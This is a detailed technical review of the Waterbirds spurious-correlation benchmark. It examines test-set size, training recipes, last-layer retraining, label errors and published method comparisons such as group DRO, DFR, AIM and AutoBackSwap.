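The test set has 642 pictures of waterbirds on land. Pasting every test waterbird onto a land background would raise that to 1,284, and all of CUB contains only 2,663 photographs that Waterbirds labels as waterbirds. With 642 pictures, a one-point lead of one network over another is about six pictures, and it reaches two standard errors only if the two networks disagree on about ten pictures or fewer.

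Training each method many times answers a slightly different question, namely which method is better on average for these particular training and test pictures. The number of seeds needed per method rises with the square of the standard deviation between seeds:

| Standard deviation between seeds | Two standard errors | 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (as for ERM) | 8 | 16 |
| 1.6 (as for reweighting by group) | about 20 | about 40 |
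| 3.4 (as for group DRO) | about 90 | about 180 |

Idrissi and colleagues' comparison and *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) both use five runs, which is too few even for the first row. *GRIT* (2025) uses a more careful procedure on a variant of Waterbirds. It tried each combination of settings with three seeds, ran the best three combinations with two more, and chose among them by the average over all five. It then trained every method with the same ten new seeds and calculated intervals from the ten paired differences. For a one-point lead, such an interval excludes zero only if the standard deviation of the differences is below about 1.4 points. *GRIT* notes that its intervals cover variation in training on one fixed dataset and do not show what would happen with newly collected data.

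## What training experiments show about the dataset

Training methods can change a network's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by more than 50 points, even with the same pictures and loss function. Sampling error is only one or two points. Training experiments also give the best evidence on whether a low-scoring network cannot recognize the birds, or can recognize them but the background changes its answer.

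### The original experiments

Sagawa and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 that had already learned from ImageNet, then trained all of its layers on Waterbirds. The training corrected the network's parameters after every 128 pictures. They kept the learning rate (the size of each correction) fixed and did not crop or flip the training pictures, which are common ways to add variety. They used three recipes:

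- Standard training had a penalty of 0.0001 on large parameter values, a learning rate of 0.001 and 300 passes through the data.
- Training with a strong penalty raised the penalty to 1.0 and lowered the learning rate to 0.00001.
- Early stopping used the standard settings but ended after one pass, or about 38 corrections.

| Recipe | Method | Worst group, training | Adjusted average, test | Worst group, test |
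|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ERM | 100.0% | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Standard | Group DRO | 100.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | ERM | 35.7% | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Strong penalty | Group DRO | 97.5% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Strong penalty and group adjustment | Group DRO | – | 93.7% | 90.5% |
| One pass | ERM | 7.1% | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| One pass | Group DRO | 74.2% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

A strong penalty stops the network from memorizing every training picture. With this penalty, the ERM network correctly classified only 20 of the 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land. After a single pass through the training data, it classified 4 correctly.

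Group adjustment, the extra term that gives small groups more weight, worked best at a strength of 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. At 4 it overcompensated, improving performance on the small groups but reducing it for landbirds on land.

The strong-penalty setup also used a learning rate 100 times lower than the standard one, because the dataset's makers chose the highest rate that kept training stable at each penalty. The drop from 60.0% to 21.3% therefore reflects both the stronger penalty and the lower learning rate.

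They also conclude that group DRO does not improve worst-group accuracy under standard training. That is true of CelebA and nearly true of MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 16.9 points higher than ERM's, a gap of more than six standard errors. Stronger regularization increased this benefit but was not necessary for it.

Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was higher than ERM's by 17 points with standard training, 63 with the strong penalty and 79 after one pass through the training data. Most of this variation comes from ERM, whose worst-group accuracy varied by 53 points across the three settings while its adjusted average accuracy varied by only 3.5. An ERM score from another paper is therefore a poor baseline unless both papers trained their models the same way.

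### Birds without backgrounds

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested the birds and backgrounds separately. They generated a new copy of Waterbirds with the makers' script and saved each cut-out bird and each scene as separate images. They could then show a network the same bird on plain grey, or the same scene without the bird.

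They trained ResNet-50 networks with ERM on four versions of the data, starting from ImageNet training each time. In three versions the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training pictures. The fourth had only birds on grey. They then tested each network on ordinary composites and on birds on grey:

| Training pictures | Worst group, composites | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
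| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches 100% of the time | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The networks differ by more than 50 points on composites but by less than 2 points on birds alone. Even the network that never saw a waterbird on land or a landbird on water in training could recognize the birds without a background, so its low score on composites, 38.4%, is mainly due to the backgrounds.

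The 50% version is the best baseline for measuring the correlation's effect, because it has the same birds and most of the same scenes as the 95% version. The correlation lowered worst-group accuracy by 18 points, from 91.9% to 73.8%.

The bottom row is harder to explain. That network was trained on grey backgrounds, so it cannot have learned from Waterbirds that water goes with waterbirds, but its worst-group accuracy on composites was only 75.2%, about the same as the network trained on the 95% version. Scenery that was absent from this training may have lowered its accuracy, or it may have kept associations between birds and scenery from ImageNet. A score in the seventies therefore does not prove that a network learned the correlation from Waterbirds.

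The "birds on grey" are the same cut-outs as in the composites, so they have the same traces of the original photographs. A network that recognized a gull by a rim of sea around it would do well on this test too. Because some species are mislabelled, a network that classified every bird correctly would score only about 93%. The network trained on birds alone scored higher than that. It probably learned some of the wrong labels, since a new copy of the dataset made with the same script should have the same errors.

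### Naming the background instead

Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the network had to classify the background and the bird became the misleading feature:

| Training pictures | Worst group, composites | Worst group, scenes without birds |
|---|---|---|
| Bird matches 50% of the time | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| Bird matches 95% of the time | 77.4% | 93.1% |
| Bird matches 100% of the time | 36.1% | 92.7% |
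| Scenes without birds | 91.8% | 92.4% |

Networks trained to classify the background relied on the bird in almost the same way that networks trained to classify the bird relied on the background. This is evidence against a general bias toward backgrounds, at least on this dataset. The networks apparently use both features whenever both predict the label.

In the bottom rows of the two tables, a network trained on scenes alone scored 91.8% on composites, while one trained on birds alone scored 75.2%. Adding a bird hardly changes how well a network classifies the scene, but adding a scene makes the bird much harder to classify, probably because the scene fills most of the picture.

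Even the network trained and tested on scenes alone misclassified 7.6% of the harder background type, perhaps because some lake scenes do not look clearly like land or water.

### How the two features combine

A network such as ResNet-50 has two parts. The *feature extractor*, which is nearly all of the network, turns a picture *x* into a list of 2,048 numbers, *e(x)*. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

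$$z(x) = w^\top e(x) + b$$

Here *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. For simplicity, let *z* be a single score, called a *logit*, where a positive value means "waterbird" and a negative value means "landbird".

Kirichenko and colleagues compared the logits for each composite with those for its bird and its scene shown separately. The separate logits added up to roughly the logit for the composite:

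$$z(\text{composite}) \approx z(\text{bird}) + z(\text{background})$$

A network can recognize a bird and still give the wrong answer. In an invented example, a duck contributes +2 to the waterbird logit and a bamboo forest contributes −3. The network correctly calls the duck a waterbird against a grey background, but in the forest the total is −1 and it answers "landbird". If new weights reduced the forest's contribution to −0.5, the total would be +1.5 and the answer would be right, with no change to the feature extractor.

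Grey pictures are an imperfect test of this account because a blank area can also influence a network. Kirichenko and colleagues describe this problem in a different dataset, where each picture has a handwritten digit in its top half and another image below. Blacking out the digit may make the picture look more like a "1" than a "0", since a "1" has fewer white pixels. So they also tested whether a new last layer could classify the complete pictures using the existing features.

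### Retraining only the last layer

Their method is DFR (deep feature reweighting), which gives an ordinary ERM network a new last layer. Here the layer learns from 133 validation pictures from each group. With *y* equal to +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, the new weights minimize

$$\sum_i \log\!\big(1 + e^{-y_i z(x_i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The first term is small when the logits have the right signs. The second term penalizes large weights and sets many weights to zero, which is useful because there are 2,048 weights and only 532 pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the layer ten times, drawing a new random sample from the larger groups each time, and averaged the weights.

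Over five runs, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% and lowered the adjusted average from 98.1% to 94.2%. The average would be expected to fall if the network relied less on the background, which usually helps in the training distribution.

Part of this improvement comes from the extra waterbirds on land in the validation set. Retraining the last layer on balanced training pictures instead gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.2%. That is a fairer comparison with group DRO, whose 91.4% in the dataset makers' main comparison also came from training pictures alone, but the two scores are too close to rank the methods.

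Researchers also trained a feature extractor without any minority-group pictures. The complete network had a worst-group accuracy of 31.9%. Retraining its last layer on balanced training pictures raised this to 89.9%, so only the last layer needed to see the minority groups.

Retraining more than the last layer on the balanced validation pictures did not improve worst-group accuracy. It was 93.1% with either the last layer or the last two layers retrained, 90.7% with the last block of layers retrained, and 35.6% with the whole network retrained from scratch. The balanced set has only a few hundred pictures, which is enough to fit a last layer but far too few to train a ResNet-50 from scratch.

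### Why the training recipe matters so much

Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight ERM recipes. All used the standard Waterbirds data, without corrections to its labels or images:

| Learning rate | Penalty | Batch size | Random crops and flips | ERM, worst group | With new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 32 | Yes | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 32 | No | 73.4% | 90.9% |
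| 0.001 | 0.01 | 32 | Yes | 24.1% | 88.0% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 32 | No | 66.4% | 90.1% |
| 0.003 | 0.001 | 32 | Yes | 71.5% | 91.9% |
| 0.003 | 0.001 | 32 | No | 76.5% | 89.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 64 | Yes | 73.5% | 93.1% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 64 | No | 69.5% | 89.0% |

ERM scores vary by 52 points across training recipes, but by only 5 with a new last layer. The recipe therefore seems to affect mainly how strongly the last layer weights the background, and much less how much information the features contain about the bird.

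The third row also shows that similar training settings can produce very different scores. It used the same learning rate, penalty, batch size and augmentation as the bird-only experiments, in which a network trained on the 95% version scored 73.8%, nearly 50 points higher. The known differences are that the bird-only networks trained for 50 passes instead of 100, and on a regenerated copy of the data. One of these may explain the gap, or the third row may be an unusual run.

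Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, asked whether group DRO learns better features than ERM or only better weights. They gave each type of network a new last layer:

| Method | Worst group, original last layer | Worst group, new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.9% | 91.1% |
| Reweighting by class | 65.4% | 90.4% |
| Group DRO with early stopping | 90.6% | 90% |

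Group DRO's lead of about 22 points disappeared. The new layer did not improve the best group DRO networks, which suggests that their weights were already close to the best available. Group DRO's features were no better than ERM's, even though the researchers tuned group DRO's settings for worst-group accuracy and did not tune ERM's.

The same experiment helps explain why group DRO needs early stopping. Izmailov and colleagues found that many group DRO networks had poor worst-group accuracy at the end of training, but a new last layer fixed this. Long training apparently gives the background more weight without removing the information about the bird. The penalty on large parameter values works in a similar way. Some penalty improved the worst-group accuracy of ordinary ERM networks, but networks trained without one did about as well with a new last layer.

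### Where the bird features come from

These results show that the features of an ERM network contain enough information to classify the birds. They do not show that the network learned those features from Waterbirds, because it started with ImageNet training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the two sources separately:

| ImageNet training | Waterbirds training | ERM, worst group | With new last layer |
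|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| No | Yes | 6.9% | 53.9% |
| Yes | No | – | 88.7% |

A network trained only on Waterbirds scored 53.9%, which is close to guessing, so it had few useful bird features. A network trained only on ImageNet, apart from its new last layer, scored 88.7%, 14 points higher than the fully trained ERM network with its original last layer. When both networks had a new last layer, training the feature extractor on Waterbirds added only about 4 points.

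So the network did most of its learning about birds before it was trained on Waterbirds. That training then determined how strongly the bird and the background influenced its answer, and it gave the background too much weight. On CelebA, by contrast, networks without ImageNet training still scored 85.0% with a new last layer. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training pictures, probably too few for a network to learn what birds look like.

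This may also resolve an apparent conflict with theory. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves that, under its assumptions, a small two-layer network quickly learns the spurious feature and barely learns the core one. That result fits the network without ImageNet training, but it does not describe a network that starts with useful bird features.

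Larger networks need even less training on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues tested ConvNeXt Large after training it on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet whose classes include many of the Waterbirds species. With a new last layer, it scored 94% without any other training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main measure of how well a method learns features, particularly with large-scale pretraining. This seems right, since a method has little room to improve features that are already good enough.

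Their best network, another version of ConvNeXt Large, had a worst-group accuracy of 97.2%. This is also above the ceiling, so the network must have classified roughly 27 or more of the 45 or so mislabelled landbirds on land as waterbirds.

### Retraining on the corrected dataset

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues trained networks on their own corrected copy of Waterbirds, in which they had relabelled the mislabelled landbirds and removed pictures with extra birds. They used ResNet-50 and reported these results:

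| Method | Group labels | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 80.8% ± 1.3 | 94.0% ± 0.2 |
| MaskTune | None | 86.4% ± 1.9 | 93.0% ± 0.7 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 89.3% ± 3.1 | 94.4% ± 0.7 |

The three methods can reasonably be compared because they used the same data. If the ranges are standard deviations over three runs, as they are in the paper's selective classification experiments, MaskTune's lead over ERM is about four standard errors. MaskTune is 2.9 points behind group DRO, a gap small enough that it could be due to variation between runs.

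Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also claim that fixing the two faults raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 60% to 80.8%. The table does not support this, because the 60% comes from the dataset's makers' standard recipe on the original data. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues reran ERM on the corrected copy but report no run of their own on the original. Their momentum and penalty settings match the makers' standard ones, but they give the learning rate, batch size and number of passes only for other datasets.

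Other researchers have had similar ERM scores without correcting the dataset. One training recipe Kirichenko and colleagues tried scored 76.5%, and Idrissi and colleagues' tuned ERM averaged 85.5%. A change of training recipe could therefore account for the whole increase from 60% to 80.8%.

Correcting the test labels can explain only a small part of the 20.8-point difference, because it would raise the makers' ERM score to 64.5% at most. At least 16 points would have to come from better training data or a different training recipe.

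Better training data probably has some effect, but there is reason to doubt that the effect is so large. If the correction changes the labels but not the backgrounds, about 69 pictures move from "waterbirds on water" to the minority group "landbirds on water", which grows from 184 to about 253. The share of water backgrounds with a waterbird falls from 85% to about 80%. But more than 98% of the forest backgrounds still have a landbird, and this part of the correlation causes the errors on waterbirds on land. That group would also lose three or four of its 56 training pictures. Removing the extra birds would also mainly affect water scenes.

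The group DRO result doesn't suggest that the corrections helped much either. Group DRO scored 89.3% on the corrected data, slightly below the 90.5% and 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reported on the original and the 90.6% that Izmailov and colleagues reported. The 89.3% has a range of ±3.1, so the corrections could still have helped by a few points. Group DRO also had less room to improve than ERM.

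The average accuracies also suggest that the two ERM results are not comparable. ERM's average was 97.3% in the original paper but 94.0% on the corrected data, although removing errors should not make the task harder. The training recipes may have differed, or the 94.0% may be a plain average over the test pictures instead of an adjusted one.

Even a proper comparison of the original and the corrected copy would measure the two corrections together, so it could not show whether the labels or the extra birds mattered more.

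### An experiment that would isolate the effect

To measure the effect of each fault, a researcher could train ERM networks with one fixed recipe on four versions of the training set:

1. the original
2. the original with only the labels corrected
3. the original with only the extra-bird pictures removed
4. the original with both corrections

The researcher should then test every network on the same pictures and score each one twice, first with the original labels and then with the corrected ones. The difference between a network's two scores is the effect of wrong test labels, while the difference between networks on the corrected labels is the effect of the training data. The researcher should also report results with and without the test pictures that contain extra birds.

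The corrections change the sizes of the groups, so two controls are necessary. Otherwise, a change in the number of minority pictures could look like an effect of cleaner data. The control for removing pictures with extra birds is a training set with the same number of randomly chosen pictures removed from each group. The control for correcting the labels is a corrected set in which some of the relabelled birds get new backgrounds to keep the 95% correlation.

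The first recipe that Kirichenko and colleagues used would be a sensible choice, because they report how much its results vary between runs. With their standard deviation of 2.4 points, training ten networks per version would give about an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. The four versions and two controls would take 60 training runs, which is practical because each training set has fewer than 5,000 pictures. If the corrected versions improved ERM by only a few points, most of the reported 20.8-point increase would have to come from the recipe.

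## Why published Waterbirds scores differ

Published worst-group accuracies for ERM on Waterbirds range from about 60% to more than 85%, even though ERM is the same procedure in every paper and most papers use the same images. Papers differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can only suggest a cause. The best clues come from papers that ran one method twice and changed only one thing.

### Eight pairs of scores

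The table lists each paper's ERM score beside its best score for a method it proposed or favoured, all at the standard 95% correlation. All the networks were pretrained on other images, and every paper that names the pretraining dataset names ImageNet.

| Paper | Network | Data | ERM, worst group | Other method, worst group | Group labels for the other method | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
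| *Just Train Twice* (2021) | ResNet-50 | Original | 72.6% | Just Train Twice, 86.7% | To choose settings | Not stated |
| Idrissi and colleagues (2021) | ResNet-50 | Original | 85.5% | Subsampling by group, 89.1% | To train and to choose settings | 5 |
| Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) | ResNet-50 | Original | 74.9% | DFR, 92.9% | To retrain the last layer | 5 |
| Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues (2022) | ResNet-50 | Corrected | 80.8% | MaskTune, 86.4% | None | Probably 3 |
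| Alshami and colleagues (2025) | ResNet-50 | Original | 71.1% | AIM, 77.3% | None in training | Not stated |
| Alshami and colleagues (2025) | ConvNeXt-tiny | Original | 81.6% | AIM, 92.7% | None in training | Not stated |
| *Automated Background Swapping* (2026) | ResNet-50 | Original | 74.9% | AutoBackSwap, 93.0% | To choose settings | 5 |
| *Automated Background Swapping* (2026) | ViT | Original | 63.1% | AutoBackSwap, 90.8% | To choose settings | 5 |

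ERM scores vary by 14 points even among ResNet-50 networks trained on the original data, far more than the one or two points of error that come from having only 642 test pictures of waterbirds on land. The methods' improvements over ERM also vary, from under 4 points to almost 28.

Average accuracies are even harder to compare, because papers calculate them differently. *Just Train Twice* reports an average of 97.3% for its ERM network and also gives the accuracy for each group: 99.3% for landbirds on land, 73.3% for landbirds on water, 72.6% for waterbirds on land and 96.3% for waterbirds on water. Weighting these by each group's share of the training set gives 97.3%, so the reported figure is the adjusted average. The plain share of correct answers on the test set would be about 86%.

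*Automated Background Swapping* (2026) instead reports the plain share of images classified correctly, which is 93.6% for its ERM network. On the same measure, this network is almost eight points better than the other one, even though its published average is almost four points lower.

The ± ranges after the scores can mislead in the same way. Alshami and colleagues list group DRO at 91.4 ± 1.1 in a table that gives ranges as standard deviations. The figure comes from Sagawa and colleagues, who give 1.1 as the standard error for a single network rather than the spread between runs.

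### One method with two different leads

Just Train Twice first trains an ERM network for a limited time (60 passes through the data for Waterbirds) and collects the training pictures that this network gets wrong. It then trains a second network, counting each of those pictures 100 times. The errors are meant to stand in for group labels, because a network that relies on the background should mostly fail on birds with the unusual background.

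In the original paper, the method's worst-group accuracy was 14.1 points higher than ERM's. Idrissi and colleagues later measured 85.6% for the same method, only about a point below the original figure. But their ERM networks averaged 85.5%, so the lead was only 0.1 points.

Both papers used ResNet-50 and chose settings by worst-group validation accuracy. *Just Train Twice* tuned ERM over the three pairs of learning rate and penalty that Sagawa and colleagues had used, while Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations for each method. The larger search probably explains much of the gap, though other details of training differed too. A weak ERM baseline can account for most of a new method's published improvement over ERM.

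The method also picks out many pictures that are not from the minority groups. The set of pictures that the first network misclassified included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of it. Based on the published proportions, the set had about 257 pictures, more than half of them waterbirds on water. The researchers suggest that the network got these wrong because waterbirds are the rarer class. These pictures were still useful, since removing them from the set lowered the final worst-group accuracy by 6 points.

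Some of them may also have been mislabelled landbirds. About 69 training pictures show a landbird on water that is labelled as a waterbird. If the first network correctly recognized one of these birds, such as a meadowlark, as a landbird, its answer would count as an error. The second network would then train on the false label at 100 times the usual weight. Any method that emphasizes training errors has this weakness, so its score could depend more on label noise than ERM's does.

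### Choosing settings with group labels

The choice of settings can matter more than the choice of method. *Just Train Twice* tuned three methods twice, once for average validation accuracy and once for worst-group validation accuracy, and then measured worst-group accuracy on the test set:

| Method | Tuned for average accuracy | Tuned for worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% |
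| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% |

CVaR DRO trains on the fraction of pictures that currently has the highest loss. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one and gives more weight to pictures on which the biased network has a high loss. None of the three methods uses group labels in training, but when tuning doesn't use them either, all three do worse than the tuned ERM network (72.6%). The researchers found that tuning for average accuracy usually led to a weaker penalty on large parameter values and to longer training, both of which are known to lower accuracy on the minority groups.

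A few group labels may be enough. Just Train Twice still scored 86.9% with a tenth of the validation set, which includes about 13 waterbirds on land, but its score fell to 76.0% with a twentieth, which includes about 7.

Two papers can also mean different things by "average validation accuracy". If *Just Train Twice* weighted its validation average as it weighted its test average, the two minority groups together made up only 5% of it, and a network could do badly on them with little effect on the average. *Automated Background Swapping* stops training at the best plain validation accuracy, to avoid using information about the backgrounds. But the minority groups make up half of the balanced validation set, so selecting by plain accuracy strongly favours networks that ignore the background.

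The stopping rule may also explain why group DRO scored only 82.2% in that paper, 9 points below Sagawa and colleagues' best published figure of 91.4%. Waterbirds on land are 11% of the validation pictures, so plain accuracy is a poor measure of accuracy on the worst group. Another possible reason is that the 91.4% came from a version of group DRO with an extra term for small groups, while the 2026 paper describes only the basic algorithm.

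Some methods go further and train on the validation set. Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the GAP*, explain that researchers do this to imitate the realistic case where a developer can get group labels for only a small part of the data. Their method first trains a network without group labels. It then trains again with an added term that favours parameters that do well on the labelled pictures, with extra weight on the rare groups.

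Waterbirds does not match that situation well, because its validation set has more minority pictures than its training set. Scores from methods that train on the validation set therefore belong in a separate column from scores of methods that only use it to decide when to stop training.

### AIM and the choice of network

Alshami and colleagues' method, AIM, makes a network discard most of each picture before it classifies the bird. A convolutional network processes a picture in stages, each of which produces a grid of features. In ConvNeXt-tiny, for example, the grid shrinks from 56 by 56 to 7 by 7. At several stages, AIM adds a small network that assigns 1 or 0 to every cell of the grid and deletes the features in cells assigned 0, so the classifier can use only the remaining features.

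Nobody tells AIM where the bird is. The masks learn only from the classification loss, plus, on Waterbirds, a penalty on their size:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = (r - \tau)^2$$

*r* is the share of cells the mask keeps, and *τ* is its target. Training starts with *τ* = 1, so the mask can keep every cell, and lowers *τ* step by step to 0.25 or 0.35.

With ConvNeXt-tiny on the standard dataset, Alshami and colleagues report worst-group accuracies between 90.7% and 92.7% for four versions of AIM, compared with 81.6% for the plain network. Anyone who quotes the 92.7% is choosing the best of the four after testing, but even the lowest is 9 points above the plain network. Smaller masks also helped in a separate experiment, where lowering the target from 40% to 10% raised one version's score from 91.9% to 94%.

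The gains were much smaller for the older ResNet networks:

| Network | 95% version, plain | 95% version, best AIM | 100% version, plain | 100% version, best AIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 81.6% | 92.7% | 39.6% | 78.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 71.1% | 77.3% | 41.3% | 52.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.6% | 82.4% | 36.5% | 38.8% |

On the standard version, a plain ConvNeXt-tiny beats ResNet-50 with AIM, so switching to the newer network raised the score more than adding AIM to ResNet-50 did. AIM's gain on ResNet-50 is uncertain, because the plain ResNet-50's scores had a standard deviation of 6 points. On the 100% version, the other ResNet-50 variant of AIM scored 40.1%, slightly below the plain ResNet-50.

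AIM's loss has no term that favours the bird over the background. In the 100% version, a patch of water predicts the training label perfectly, so a mask that keeps only water could satisfy both the classification loss and the size penalty. AIM therefore seems to depend on the network already having bird features that are easy to use. ConvNeXt-tiny may have better bird features than the ResNets, though Alshami and colleagues don't test this explanation.

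They also asked 107 people to compare heat maps of the regions that influenced each network's answer. In 70.7% of comparisons between ConvNeXt-tiny with and without AIM, participants chose the AIM map as more clearly focused on the main object. This supports the claim that AIM moves the network's attention towards the bird, at least for ConvNeXt-tiny on the 100% version.

*Automated Background Swapping* also tried a newer type of network, a vision transformer (ViT), which divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another. Every earlier method it tested scored lower with the ViT than with ResNet-50, and ERM's standard deviation rose from 3.3 to 10.4 points. The researchers converted the ResNet-50 settings by a general rule and did not retune them, so the ViT scores may reflect poor settings more than a weakness of the architecture.

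### AutoBackSwap and its 287 hand-labelled pictures

AutoBackSwap, the method in *Automated Background Swapping*, breaks the correlation by making new training pictures:

1. One person marked the bird in 287 training pictures, about 6% of the training set. Each picture had a grid of 16 by 16 squares, and the annotator marked every square that contained part of the bird. This took a little over four hours, or just under a minute per picture.
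2. A small network learned from these pictures to find birds, then processed the whole training set. It made two masks for each picture: a tight one for cutting out the bird, so that little scenery came with it, and a second one for removing the bird completely from the scene.
3. An image-completion program filled the hole in each scene.
4. During training, the computer rotated, resized and moved the birds and pasted them onto random scenes. Half of the scenes came from pictures of landbirds and half from pictures of waterbirds.

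The last step needs no background labels, because the type of bird predicts the background well in the training set. Using the true background labels instead of the bird type raised worst-group accuracy only from 93.0% to 93.8%.

The researchers trained each method on the full training set and again without the 240 minority pictures. These are the worst-group accuracies for ResNet-50, averaged over five runs:

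| Method | Full training set | Without minority groups |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| ERM with heavy augmentation | 74.3% | 15.9% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang and colleagues' method | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% |

On the full training set, AutoBackSwap leads DFR by only 2.3 points. When the minority groups are removed from training, it leads by 13 points or more, because group DRO and DFR need examples that break the correlation and none remain. Chang and colleagues' method, which also edits birds and backgrounds, held up much better than the rest, but it used CUB's exact masks for every training picture, whereas AutoBackSwap used rough outlines for 287.

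Rough outlines were good enough as long as they included the whole bird. In a further experiment, marking every square that the bird touched lowered accuracy only slightly, but marking only the squares it filled completely lowered accuracy a lot, presumably because the cut-outs lost heads, legs and tails.

Waterbirds suits AutoBackSwap unusually well, because the method trains on composites made in almost the same way as the test pictures. Some of its advantage could come from that training. In Spawrious, a set of dog pictures, an image generator draws the dog and the scene together. AutoBackSwap still had the best score among the trained methods in most of the comparisons there, so training on composites can't be the whole explanation.

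The method also starts with information that ERM lacks, since its designers knew that the background was the problem and the bird was not. They tuned its settings by hand, using worst-group validation accuracy among other measures, so the method uses group labels for tuning even though it doesn't use them in training. They tuned the methods they compared it with in the same way, so this doesn't make their comparison unfair.

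### The overlap between CUB and ImageNet

Nearly all the networks in the published comparisons were pretrained on ImageNet, so Caltech's warning that ImageNet includes some CUB photographs applies to them. Caltech doesn't say how many, so how much this matters depends on how large the overlap could be.

A simple calculation limits the damage. Suppose a network is right about a share *a* of the birds it has never met, and that a share *o* of the test birds were in ImageNet. In the worst case, it gets all of the familiar birds right, and its measured accuracy is

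$$A = a + o\,(1 - a)$$

For a network with a true accuracy of 90%, a 5% overlap would add half a percentage point, and a 20% overlap would add two points. The inflation is larger for weaker networks. With a true accuracy of 60%, a 5% overlap would add two points.

The real effect is probably smaller than this worst case, because the test shows familiar birds on new backgrounds and the task differs from the one in earlier training. Comparing networks with different earlier training is less reliable than comparing methods that start from the same network, because one network's earlier training may have included more of the test birds.

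The overlap matters more for claims about what networks learned from Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues' ImageNet-trained network scored 88.7% with only a new last layer. Most of that score must come from general bird features the network learned from ImageNet, because memorized photographs could explain it only if a very large part of the test set were in ImageNet.

Researchers could settle the question by searching for near-duplicates between the 5,794 original CUB test photographs and ImageNet's training pictures, dropping the composites whose bird photographs appear in both, and scoring existing networks again without retraining.

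### Models that never trained on Waterbirds

*Automated Background Swapping* also tested three large general-purpose models without training them on Waterbirds. CLIP compares a picture with pieces of text, here the two class names, and picks the closest match. SAM 3 outlines whatever a text prompt names, and the researchers took the class with the larger outlined area as its answer. Qwen3-VL-Thinking gives written answers to questions about pictures, and the researchers told it to ignore the background and answer in one word.

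| Model | Plain test accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.0% | 31.5% |
| SAM 3 | 64.1% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 86.5% | 70.6% |

CLIP and SAM 3 had lower plain accuracy than a program that always answered "landbird", which would score 77.8%. Both also had lower worst-group accuracy than the ERM networks trained on Waterbirds.

CLIP's scores measure something different from an ERM network's. An ERM network trains on thousands of pictures in which the background nearly always matches the bird, and the test measures how much of that pattern it learned. CLIP never trained on those pictures. If it associates water with waterbirds, it learned this from ordinary photographs and captions, in which waterbirds usually do appear near water.

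CLIP's accuracy also depends on the class names. A trained network could learn classes called "A" and "B" just as well, but the names are CLIP's only information about the classes. "Landbird" is a rare word, and "waterbird" contains "water", so a lake may match "waterbird" whatever bird is in front of it. On Spawrious, where the classes are dog breeds, CLIP's worst-group accuracy was between 79.6% and 92.4%. The researchers attribute this to the many dogs in its training data and to a weaker link between breeds and backgrounds, but the familiar class names probably helped too. Using CLIP to identify the species, then looking up whether that species is a waterbird, would fix the problem with the class names but not the one with the backgrounds.

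Qwen3-VL-Thinking had a further advantage because its prompt told it to ignore the background. The researchers report that its performance dropped significantly without this instruction, which ERM networks don't receive. Prompting the model this way is sensible, but the resulting 70.6% doesn't show whether it would have avoided relying on the background without being told.

Wrong labels also lower the score of a model that identifies birds correctly, but they can't account for most of Qwen3-VL-Thinking's errors. If its worst group was waterbirds on land, it got about 189 of the 642 pictures wrong, and at most about 45 of those were landbirds mislabelled as waterbirds. Its accuracy on the real waterbirds in that group was therefore at most 76%. This result is for one 2025 model with one prompt, and newer models may do considerably better.

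### The dispute over the benchmark

Li and colleagues mainly object that Waterbirds has only one misleading cue. They call it a "useful simplified setting", but argue that a method can do well on it by making a network rely less on the background and more on some other misleading cue.

To check this, Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, where the network has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture has a car in the middle, an urban or rural background, and a second object on the right, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training pictures, independently of each other, so neither matches in only 0.25% of them. Li and colleagues measure how far accuracy falls when only the background doesn't match, when only the object doesn't, and when neither does. They use these drops instead of worst-group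 accuracy, which mainly reflects the pictures where neither matches.

They found that many existing methods reduced the effect of one cue but increased that of the other. They could not have found this with Waterbirds, because it has only one labelled cue.

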